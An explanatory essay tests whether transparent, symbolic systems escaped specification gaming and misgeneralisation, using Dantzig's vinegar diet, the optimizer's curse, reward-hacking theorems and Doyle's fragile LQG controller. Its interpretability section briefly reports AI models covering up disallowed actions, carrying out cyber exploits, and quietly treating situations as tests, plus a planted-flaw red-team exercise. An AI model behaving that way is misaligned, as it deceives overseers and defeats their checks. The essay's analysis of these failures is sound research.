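# Did transparent and symbolic AI systems avoid specification gaming and misgeneralisation?

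## The claim that opacity causes misalignment, and what would test it

A transparent AI system is one whose working parts, such as rules, equations or program text, a person can read. Researchers have built such systems since the 1950s. Many were symbolic, meaning that they reached conclusions by chaining together explicit statements like "if x is a bird, then x can fly". The large AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which store what they have learned as billions of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust them a little at a time, so that the network's errors on its training examples shrink. People call these networks opaque because someone can read every weight and still learn almost nothing about what the network will do next.

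Some neural networks exploit loopholes in their tasks, and some carry behaviour learned in training into situations where it does harm. Many people believe that AI systems fail in these ways because nobody can read what is inside them. This belief can be roughly tested, because AI programs that people could read existed for decades before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) became dominant. If opacity causes the failures, those programs should have been largely free of them.

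### Gaming and misgeneralisation

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while defeating its author's purpose. Suppose a company tells a scheduling program to minimise the average time that a customer complaint stays open, and the program closes every complaint as soon as it arrives. The average drops to nearly zero, but no customer gets any help. The company wanted satisfied customers but could not measure satisfaction, so it used a proxy, a quantity it could measure. Gaming also requires an optimiser, a procedure that searches many candidates for the one that scores best on an objective. A weak search may miss the trick, but a thorough one will find it if it scores best. Specification gaming includes cases where the objective is sound but the system that computes it is faulty, as when a game-playing agent finds a bug that awards millions of points.

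Misgeneralisation means applying a rule or goal that fitted the original cases to new cases where it is wrong, and it can happen without any search. For example, if the bird rule above was written with sparrows in mind, a program that applies it to a penguin will conclude that the penguin can fly. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or trained on and those it later handles.

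The penguin error is a simple failure outside the program's domain. In goal misgeneralisation, the system competently pursues the wrong goal. For example, suppose developers train an agent in mazes where the exit is always behind a green door, then put it in a maze where the exit door is red and a green cupboard stands in a corner. The agent takes the shortest route to the cupboard. It can still navigate mazes, but it has learned to seek green things instead of the exit. The developers could not have discovered this by watching it in the training mazes, because both goals led it to the same door. They would have noticed a problem sooner if the agent had bumped into walls instead.

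This matters particularly for symbolic systems such as planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A person types in that goal, so the planner cannot learn "green" as a goal by accident. But the person can still type in a bad proxy, which the planner will then pursue competently, and that is specification gaming. Explicit goals do prevent one kind of failure, but we need the historical cases to judge how much of the problem they only move from learning to specification.

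### Two claims in one sentence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many worries about generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and that people could deal with them far more easily if they could interpret the models.

The claim that the risks are consequences of opacity is causal. It means that opacity brings about the failures, so readable systems should show fewer of them. The claim that interpretable models would make the risks easier to address is diagnostic and weaker. It means that opacity makes failures harder to predict, find and repair. One can accept the diagnostic claim and reject the causal one, just as one can accept that a doctor without an X-ray machine will miss fractures without thinking that the lack of a machine causes them.

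Nearly all of Amodei's further points support the diagnostic claim. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. People who worry about deceptive models cannot settle their argument with sceptics, because nobody can catch a model planning a deception. People can find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, only by trial and error. Lenders cannot use the models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. In all these examples, the lack of understanding is itself the harm or delays a remedy, but none of them explains how opacity would lead a model to deceive anyone.

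The essay comes closest to describing a causal mechanism when it discusses training. Amodei wrote that, because of how training works, AI systems may learn by themselves to deceive people and may become inclined to seek power, "in a way that ordinary deterministic software never will". "Deterministic" is an odd word for the contrast, since a network with fixed weights also computes the same thing each time from the same input, apart from any randomness its operators add when they pick the output. The essay's examples make the intended contrast clearer. A video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets the customer tip the driver, because a human programmed it to do so. Neural networks are instead "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

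But then the cause of misalignment is that the system is grown, rather than that it is opaque. Training produces unreadable weights and may also produce unwanted aims, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other. On this reading, a perfectly readable system produced by a search would share the danger. The remark about ordinary software also assumes that a hand-written program does only what a human put into it, and we can check that assumption against history.

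A footnote in the same essay fits the diagnostic claim better than the causal one. Amodei recommends that developers use interpretability sparingly, as an independent check, and not train against it. If they trained a model to produce clean readings, the readings would become another proxy for the behaviour they want and would stop being independent evidence.

### The case for explicit knowledge and for interpretable models

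Others want to replace opaque systems, or at least pair them with readable ones. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) object that language models produce output that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They propose an AI that people educate with curated facts and rules of thumb, from which an inference engine, a program that reasons logically, draws conclusions. Each conclusion has a chain of steps behind it, and each step can record where its knowledge came from, so a person can audit the whole argument. Their example is Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to write down common sense in logical form. They expect that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine this approach with language models.

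The audit trail is a good reason to believe the diagnostic claim, but a weaker reason to believe the causal one. Valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true in the case at hand. The program with the bird rule would print a valid derivation: this animal is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds can fly, so this animal can fly. An auditor would find the false premise in seconds, but only if somebody doubted the conclusion enough to look.

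Auditing also depends on who has access to the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up that shares Lenat and Marcus's low opinion of language models as reasoners, describes Cyc's reception outside its parent company, Cycorp, as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc is a closed system. Most outside researchers could not read its contents, even if Cycorp's staff could.

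Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes about statistical models used to make decisions about people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues for models that are interpretable from the start over black boxes explained afterwards. Explaining a black box, in Rudin's view, is likely to perpetuate bad practice in places such as courts and hospitals. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term "black box" both to calculations too complicated for a human to understand and to calculations that an owner keeps secret. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. The paper also questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and recommends aiming for an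 interpretable model of equal accuracy.

Opacity can plausibly cause harm through a model's users, who make bad decisions when they rely on a model whose mistakes they cannot see. But this gives no reason to expect that a readable model fitted to the same data would have learned fewer wrong rules.

### Whether a readable system of equal ability could exist

The advice to build readable systems assumes that a readable system could do the same job as an opaque one. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) writes that this is probably false for general intelligence. The title plays on the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a rectangular block of numbers). People who worry about AI often use this phrase for neural networks, and infer that researchers should build AI from something else.

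The essay gives three arguments. First, evolution and human engineers have both searched for general intelligence for a long time, and everything that worked consists of huge numbers of simple connected units. Second, among such systems, matrices on a digital computer are about the easiest to study because, unlike in a brain, every operation happens in step and anyone can copy the numbers out. The third argument, which bears most on older AI, is that a big language model is hard to understand because its training text covers everything people write about. Researchers have fully reverse-engineered some small networks, and in larger ones they have found single neurons that respond to Catholicism or to Pokémon. Any other kind of model that predicted the same text equally well would have to encode as much about the world, and would be as hard to understand.

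No experiment supports that last step. 1a3orn presents it as a question with a "deeply obvious" answer and adds a confident prediction. The step is still plausible, because a rulebook covering everything in a library would itself fill a library. But the essay's own evidence also gives a reason to doubt it. Each time researchers reverse-engineer part of a network, they produce a shorter, readable account of what that part does, which somebody might in principle have written directly. Nobody has shown whether this holds for whole models.

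Rudin and 1a3orn disagree less than it seems. Rudin is writing about decisions in courts and clinics, where a short model may capture most of what can be learned from the data, while 1a3orn is writing about a model of all written language. Both can be right, which would make historical comparisons harder to interpret. The old symbolic programs were readable partly because they covered so little, so when a small readable program behaves better than a large opaque one, the reason may be its size rather than its readability.

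The argument continues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), which responds to a report by the company Goodfire that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire could discard the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of network and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also found that most neurons fire for a single kind of reason that a person can name. The response praises the work and focuses on the data, as its title indicates.

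### Where the attempt to read neural networks stands

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In an early statement that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues described its purpose as explaining current safety problems, identifying new ones and perhaps anticipating those of future models. These aims are diagnostic and don't imply that a legible network would have had fewer problems to begin with.

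In 2025 Amodei was hopeful about interpretability. Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that match concepts people can recognise, in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, though even a small model might hold a billion or more. In one exercise a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

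The more ambitious programme has since lost support. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help directly. According to the interviewer Wiblin, Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, now regards its most ambitious vision as probably dead. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from the long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is that there have been real incidents, including cyber exploits against real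 people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. In April 2025, Amodei had written that nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI deception.

Newer tools translate a network's internal state into English, rather than breaking it into components as older tools did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns an activation, the list of numbers inside a network at a given moment, into a passage of English. The second sees only that passage and tries to rebuild the numbers. A closer match earns a higher reward, so the English has to carry information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so in its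 output. They confirmed their findings by independent means, which was necessary because the training rewards descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activation and does not directly reward accurate ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is about how badly after-the-fact explanations can mislead. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "significant" brain responses because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons it made. Similarly, several of the main interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Because a rule in a symbolic program is the mechanism itself, while an explanation of a network is an estimate that can be wrong, the old symbolic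 programs are a cleaner test of whether opacity causes misalignment than any partly decoded network.

### Four things that "transparent" can mean

In the weakest sense of the word, a system is "transparent" if its symbols have meanings and a reader can follow what each line does. Most symbolic programs are transparent in this sense, at least to people who have access to them, but a reader may still be missing a good deal.

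People can read a rule without knowing the reasons for it. A rule may set a threshold at 40 with no note of why, and anyone who wants to change it has to guess the threshold's purpose. The medical program MYCIN, for example, contained rules whose justification nobody had written into the program.

Being able to read a rule also doesn't guarantee being able to foresee its consequences. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Every step is visible and simple enough for a child to follow. Starting from 6, the rule reaches 1 in 8 steps, but starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Mathematicians tried for decades to prove that every starting number reaches 1, and failed. Their only general way to learn what the rule does to a particular number was to run it.

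Finally, a person may understand the process that produced the system. People understand this process fairly well for neural networks, because gradient descent is a short, well-documented procedure. Amodei compares trained networks to snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. A program produced by simulated evolution can be readable and have a well-understood origin, but its lines have no reasons behind them, unlike those of a hand-written program, because no person chose them.

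To prevent specification gaming, someone has to foresee the consequences of an objective. The complaint program's objective was a single plain sentence that any manager could read, but reading it more carefully would not have helped much. A manager would find the loophole only by looking for easy ways to satisfy the sentence, and the optimiser does that faster. Predicting misgeneralisation depends more on knowing the reasons behind a rule. Someone who knows that the bird rule was written with sparrows in mind can guess where it will fail.

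### What older systems can settle

The strong form of the causal claim implies that readable systems do not game their objectives or misapply their rules. A weaker form is that they do these things less often than opaque systems with the same task and search power. If only the diagnostic claim is true, readable systems may fail just as often, but people should find the failures by reading the program, sometimes before anyone gets hurt, and should be able to fix the faulty line without breaking others. Evidence against the diagnostic claim would be repeated cases in which people could read the program but noticed the problem only after the output looked strange.

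If search rather than opacity causes gaming, systems should game more when the optimiser is stronger or the proxy is weaker, and readability should make little difference. Hand-written programs that do no search would then hardly ever game, though they would still misgeneralise. If 1a3orn is right, symbolic programs should also become harder to understand as they cover more of the world, until even their builders cannot predict what they will do.

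The historical evidence consists mostly of anecdotes, which cannot give failure rates. The best-known catalogue of gaming examples grows when people submit cases that surprised them, and nobody records the thousands of systems that did what their makers wanted. Changes in vocabulary also skew the collection. When a 1970s program drew an absurd conclusion, its author probably called it a bug and fixed it, while the same behaviour in a neural network might now lead to a paper.

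A subtler bias arises if the diagnostic claim is true and failures are easier to notice in readable systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 readable systems fail, and 100 of 1,000 opaque ones do too. If people notice and publish 80 of the failures in the readable systems but only 40 of those in the opaque ones, readable systems will seem to fail twice as often. The larger this difference in detection is, the less a simple count of published cases can tell us about the causal claim.

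Comparing failure rates would require matched pairs of systems, one readable and the other not, with the same task, data and search, and a count of every failure. Such pairs are rare in the historical record, but there are detailed accounts of single cases, and one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that readable systems never fail in these ways. These accounts can also test the diagnostic claim, since a good one usually includes who noticed the failure and whether they did so by reading the program or by looking at its output.

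## Dantzig's diet program and the 500 gallons of vinegar

In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Its first large test was finding the cheapest adequate diet. The economist George Stigler had already worked out, by trial and judgement, a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the simplex method to Stigler's 77 foods and 9 nutritional requirements, and got the cost down to $39.69.

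*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes what happened when Dantzig tried this on himself. In the early 1950s he was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals from over 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because diets leave people hungry, he wanted the menu that would make him feel fullest. He couldn't measure fullness, so he used a proxy, the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. Without the subtraction, the program would presumably have chosen plain water. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy to plan his own meals this way, because people solve such models to get schedules for others to follow.

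### The four menus

Dantzig's wife, Anne, found the first menu "a bit weird but conceivable" until he read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig looked for a mistake and found that his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water. All its weight therefore counted towards fullness, and he decided that vinegar wasn't a food.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. At breakfast, Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit out the broth. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped bouillon at three cubes a day. By his account, this is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The date of his paper on the subject, *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming*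 (Dantzig, 1955), fits that account.

The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, so Dantzig put an upper bound on bran too. The following menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Dantzig never set a bound on molasses. By then Anne had tired of the game and put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

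Dantzig published this story nearly 40 years later, and its quantities are somewhat doubtful. Five hundred gallons is about 1,900 litres, which fits under 1,500 calories only if the data gave vinegar less than one calorie per litre. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook section that retells the story, gives "several liters" instead and says only that the story's truth is "not entirely out of the question".

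The textbook's exercise shows the same effect without relying on anyone's memory. A restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and some pickled cucumbers that it probably can't sell. The cheapest solution puts 290 grams of pickled cucumber next to every dish. The program fits in seven printed lines, and anyone can check it by hand.

### How one food takes over

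Solving a linear program means finding the amounts of some items that give the best total score within certain limits, where the score and the limits are all weighted sums. In the notation of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Dantzig (2024), the task is to find amounts x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax = b and minimise cx. For a diet, x lists the amount of each food, A holds the nutrients in a unit of each food, b holds the requirements, and c holds each food's cost per unit. To maximise fullness, one minimises its negative. A limit such as "at most 1,500 calories" becomes an equation once the programmer adds a variable for the unused calories.

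Every quantity in the program is a weighted sum, so the two-hundredth bouillon cube counts for as much as the first, and no term in the objective rewards variety. *The Simplex Method* (Dantzig, 1956) describes a procedure that, given m equations, picks m variables, sets all the others to zero, and keeps improving its choice until it reaches the optimum. If Dantzig's program had Stigler's nine nutrients plus a calorie limit, at most ten of the 500 foods could appear on the first menu.

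A program with three foods and a single constraint, 1,500 calories, shows how this works. All the figures are invented.

| Food (100 g) | Calories | Dry weight | Dry weight per calorie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 250 | 65 g | 0.26 g |
| Cabbage | 25 | 8 g | 0.32 g |
| Vinegar, correct entry | 20 | 1 g | 0.05 g |
| Vinegar, water entered as zero | 20 | 100 g | 5 g |

The choice of food depends only on the last column. If the best food provides r grams of dry weight per calorie, no mixture can provide more than 1,500 × r grams, and a diet of that food alone provides that amount. With the correct entries, vinegar ranks last and the optimal diet is 6 kilograms of cabbage, which has a dry weight of 480 grams. The wrong entry moves vinegar to first place, so the optimal diet becomes 7.5 kilograms of vinegar, with a supposed dry weight of 7,500 grams.

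Correcting the entry brings back the 6 kilograms of cabbage, which is still not an acceptable diet. The data are now right, but the program lacks a constraint. If we cap cabbage at 1 kilogram, it supplies 250 calories, and the other 1,250 come from 500 grams of bread, the next food in the ranking. In the same way, after Dantzig capped bran, the program added molasses.

The vinegar and bouillon menus had different causes. The vinegar menu came from a false statement about vinegar. The entry for bouillon may have been accurate, but nothing in the program specified that too much salt is harmful. Dantzig's patch limited bouillon cubes rather than salt, so another salty food could have replaced them. Both menus were specification gaming, because they scored extremely well on the stated objective but were useless to Dantzig.

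Data errors are a general problem for linear programs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 programs from a standard collection and found that slight changes to the data could make an optimal plan badly violate its constraints. They also computed "robust" plans, which stay within the limits across a range of possible data, and these were almost as good as the originals. Robust plans can protect against a wrong entry in the data, but not against a missing constraint.

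### Why searching for the best finds the errors

The vinegar came from an extreme error, but small random errors have a similar effect. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with 500, about the number of foods on Dantzig's cards, it is about 3.0.

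*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the pick's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the pick's averages zero or more.

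The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time. The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which a reader noticed and Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement made beforehand of what values are plausible. In the invented table, vinegar's 5 grams per calorie is more than 15 times the figure for cabbage, and a sensible prior would discount it heavily. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer is hierarchical modelling, which estimates the prior from the options themselves, using 499 foods to judge what is normal for the 500th. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler used this kind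 of model, as did an overlapping paper that the statistician co-wrote a year later.

Maximisation also meant that Dantzig was likely to discover only the mistakes in his 500 entries that made a food look better than it was. If his source had listed some nourishing food as pure water, the program would have left it off the menu, and nobody would have asked why.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

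Even with accurate data, dry weight would not have been the same thing as a good diet. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can differ from the true objective and still be safe. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects numerical rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of the available policies in opposite orders. If they don't, switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can never lower the true value.

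One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

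The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best score. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

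The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, with frequencies instead of amounts of food, so a diet can illustrate the argument. Suppose the proxy counts a gram of bran and a gram of bread equally, but the bran is really worth half as much. Swapping 6 grams of bread for 10 grams of bran raises the proxy by 4 and lowers the true value by 1. Whenever the two sets of weights aren't proportional, a swap like this exists, and it can always be made small enough to stay inside an open set.

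Skalse and colleagues proved the more hopeful result that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't simply copy the reward function's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line, a condition their proof had left out.

The 2026 paper also extends the main theorem from wrong objectives to wrong models of the world, which are closer to the vinegar error and also matter for optimal controllers that rely on their model. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a model that doesn't match the true ranking exactly will reverse the order of some pair, leaving aside cases where every policy scores the same. The paper also gives a limit on how far ahead one can safely plan. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities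 are off by at most 0.01, and the designer can tolerate reversals of up to 1 unit of reward, planning is safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends that horizon to only 101 steps.

These theorems are about what could go wrong, and a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it includes cases where a policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. That definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Under it, such a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy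 does. If the reference policy is Dantzig's ordinary dinner, the vinegar menu was clearly worse.

The theorem's conditions concern the environment, the two objectives and the set of available policies, so it makes no difference whether a policy is a page of rules or a billion weights. Readability could matter indirectly, because there are only finitely many rule lists short enough for a person to read, and safe proxies exist for finite sets. But the benefit would come from having fewer policies to choose from, and would be the same if nobody read them. A finite set also doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is safe. The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, and rewarding it only for cleaning the attic is still hackable.

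### What reading the program achieved

Dantzig had chosen the objective himself and could look up any number in the program, but he still found every fault by looking at a menu or, in the case of the bouillon, by tasting it. Checking 500 entries for water content is tedious, and he had no reason to suspect vinegar until it appeared in the computer's diet. Reading the entries could not have shown him a wrong one for salt, because the program had no limit on salt, and someone would have had to think of bouillon to notice that a limit was missing.

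Readability helped Dantzig a great deal once he had seen an absurd menu. He traced the vinegar to a single entry by the next day, and a cup of broth and a phone call were enough to explain the bouillon. This supports the diagnostic claim about finding and repairing faults, but not about predicting them. The strong causal claim fails because the program was about as readable as software gets and still gamed its objective four times in a row.

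Dantzig was also lucky that his errors were so large. Suppose the vinegar entry in the invented table is correct, but someone has typed 85 grams instead of 65 for the dry weight of bread. Bread then provides 0.34 grams per calorie and beats cabbage, so the program recommends 600 grams of bread a day. This is the wrong answer by the program's own objective, but it looks far more sensible than 6 kilograms of cabbage, so nobody would go back to check the entry for bread.

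## Flight controllers and optimal control

Dantzig could read his computer's menu and reject it, but a controller sends its commands straight to a machine, often many times a second, so a mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Most controllers work by feedback. They measure how far the machine is from where it should be and push it back. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and an autopilot does it with an aircraft's orientation.

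A controller's gain is the size of its push for each unit of error. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and every few seconds a controller changes the temperature by the gain times the current error. With a gain of 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. With a gain of 1.5, the water goes to 5 degrees too hot, then 2.5 too cold, and settles. With a gain of 2.1, it goes to 11 degrees too hot, then 12.1 too cold, and the swings keep growing. Engineers call a controller stable if errors die away, which here requires a gain below 2. A gain of 1.5 leaves some margin, because the valve could be almost a third stronger than the designer assumed without making the shower unstable.

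Control engineers describe their controllers with equations and can often prove that a controller is stable before anyone builds it. If systems fail because they are opaque, these controllers should be among the safest machines.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is the best possible controller for the machine its designer describes. The description must be linear, meaning that the machine's motion is a weighted sum of its current state, the controller's push and random disturbances. The disturbances are Gaussian, or normally distributed. The controller minimises a quadratic quantity, the sum of squared errors and squared pushes.

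An LQG controller consists of a Kalman filter and a regulator. The filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements by running a simulation alongside the machine and correcting the simulation when it disagrees with the measurements. The regulator multiplies these estimates by fixed gains to get the control signal. If the model of the machine and its noise is correct, no other controller does better on average at minimising the chosen objective.

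When sensors can measure the whole state exactly, the regulator needs no filter, and engineers had proved that it then stays stable if the actuator (the part that does the pushing) has any strength above half of what was assumed. They did not know whether any such guarantee still held when a filter was needed. In August 1978 John Doyle, an engineer at Honeywell in Minneapolis, published a two-page note about guaranteed margins, with the abstract "There are none," which showed that no such guarantee holds for regulators with a filter.

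Doyle's counterexample is a machine with two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the controller's push and w is random noise of intensity σ. The only measurement is x₁ plus noise of intensity 1. If the controller does nothing, any deviation from zero grows exponentially. The optimal controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means the designer cares much more about errors than about effort.

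The optimal push is −f times the sum of the two estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the measured and estimated x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 60, both square roots are 8 and both gains are 10.

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the push that the controller orders, while the filter's simulation still assumes that m is 1. Whether deviations die away depends on the roots of this polynomial:

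s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (16 + 200(m − 1))s + 1 + (1 − m) × 100

Deviations can die away only if every coefficient is positive. With the assumed actuator, the last coefficient is 1. With an actuator 1% stronger, m is 1.01, the last coefficient is zero, and the controller no longer brings the machine back. At 2% stronger, deviations double about every 16 seconds, if the equations measure time in seconds. A weaker actuator also causes trouble, but only when it is about 7% weaker than assumed.

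With exact measurements of x₁ and x₂, the regulator's gain of 10 would work with any actuator more than a fifth as strong as assumed. The filter makes the controller fragile because it simulates the effect of every push using the wrong actuator strength, so it keeps producing estimates for a slightly different machine.

For other weights, the controller fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). The gains d and f are always above 4, so every version of this controller fails if the actuator is 6.25% too strong, and higher weights shrink the margin towards zero. Doyle pointed out that engineers' folklore recommended putting less weight on effort or assuming more noise to make a design less sensitive. Both changes shrink the margin, so engineers had drawn the wrong conclusion even though they had the equations.

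Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for fictitious noise. Engineers developed this idea into a method called loop transfer recovery. *Loop Transfer Recovery*, a chapter of lecture notes from MIT, advises against using a plain LQG design directly, even though the regulator and the filter are each robust on their own. In Doyle's example, the noise enters both equations, and adding more of it never helps. If the designer instead assumes very large noise that enters only where the controller's push does, the design recovers nearly all the lost margin. With q at 1, the controller then works with actuators from about half to more than 100 times the assumed strength.

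In robust control, a field that grew out of such results, the designer plans for a range of possible machines instead of a single one. The designer might require stability for every m between 0.8 and 1.25 and accept somewhat worse performance on the machine thought most likely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust plans for linear programs follow the same idea, and both methods protect only against the kinds of error that someone listed.

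Doyle's machine isn't especially hard to control, either. An ordinary industrial controller, tuned by a standard rule of thumb, keeps it stable as long as the actuator is more than about a third as strong as assumed. The fragility came from optimising for one exact description of the machine. As with the optimiser's curse, nothing in the objective favoured leaving a margin for errors in that description.

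This is misgeneralisation, because a rule that was right for the assumed machine failed on a slightly different one. Calling it specification gaming would stretch the term, because the controller fails by its stated measure on the real machine, where the errors and pushes grow without limit.

 

Readability helped more here than it helped Dantzig, because anyone who thinks to check the actuator's strength can find the failure by hand calculation before anyone builds the machine.

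### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It flew at six times the speed of sound and climbed above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail to push against. A gain high enough for thin air is far too high for the denser air below. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot chose the gain. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, made by Doyle's later employer, which set its own gain in flight.

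The pilot's stick specified how fast the aircraft should rotate. The MH-96 compared this with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail accordingly. To choose the gain, it monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability would first appear. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, wrote the rule as a single line:

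y = |filtered output| − k

Here k is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The gain rose while y was negative and fell when y became positive, so the X-15-3 flew with the highest gain that kept the oscillation small.

This worked well for most of the MH-96's 65 flights, and the system tolerated the kind of error that makes Doyle's controller fail. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 damped out unwanted motion earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain system did, and its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data in advance. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable even with stability figures so bad that a pilot could not have stayed in control without it.

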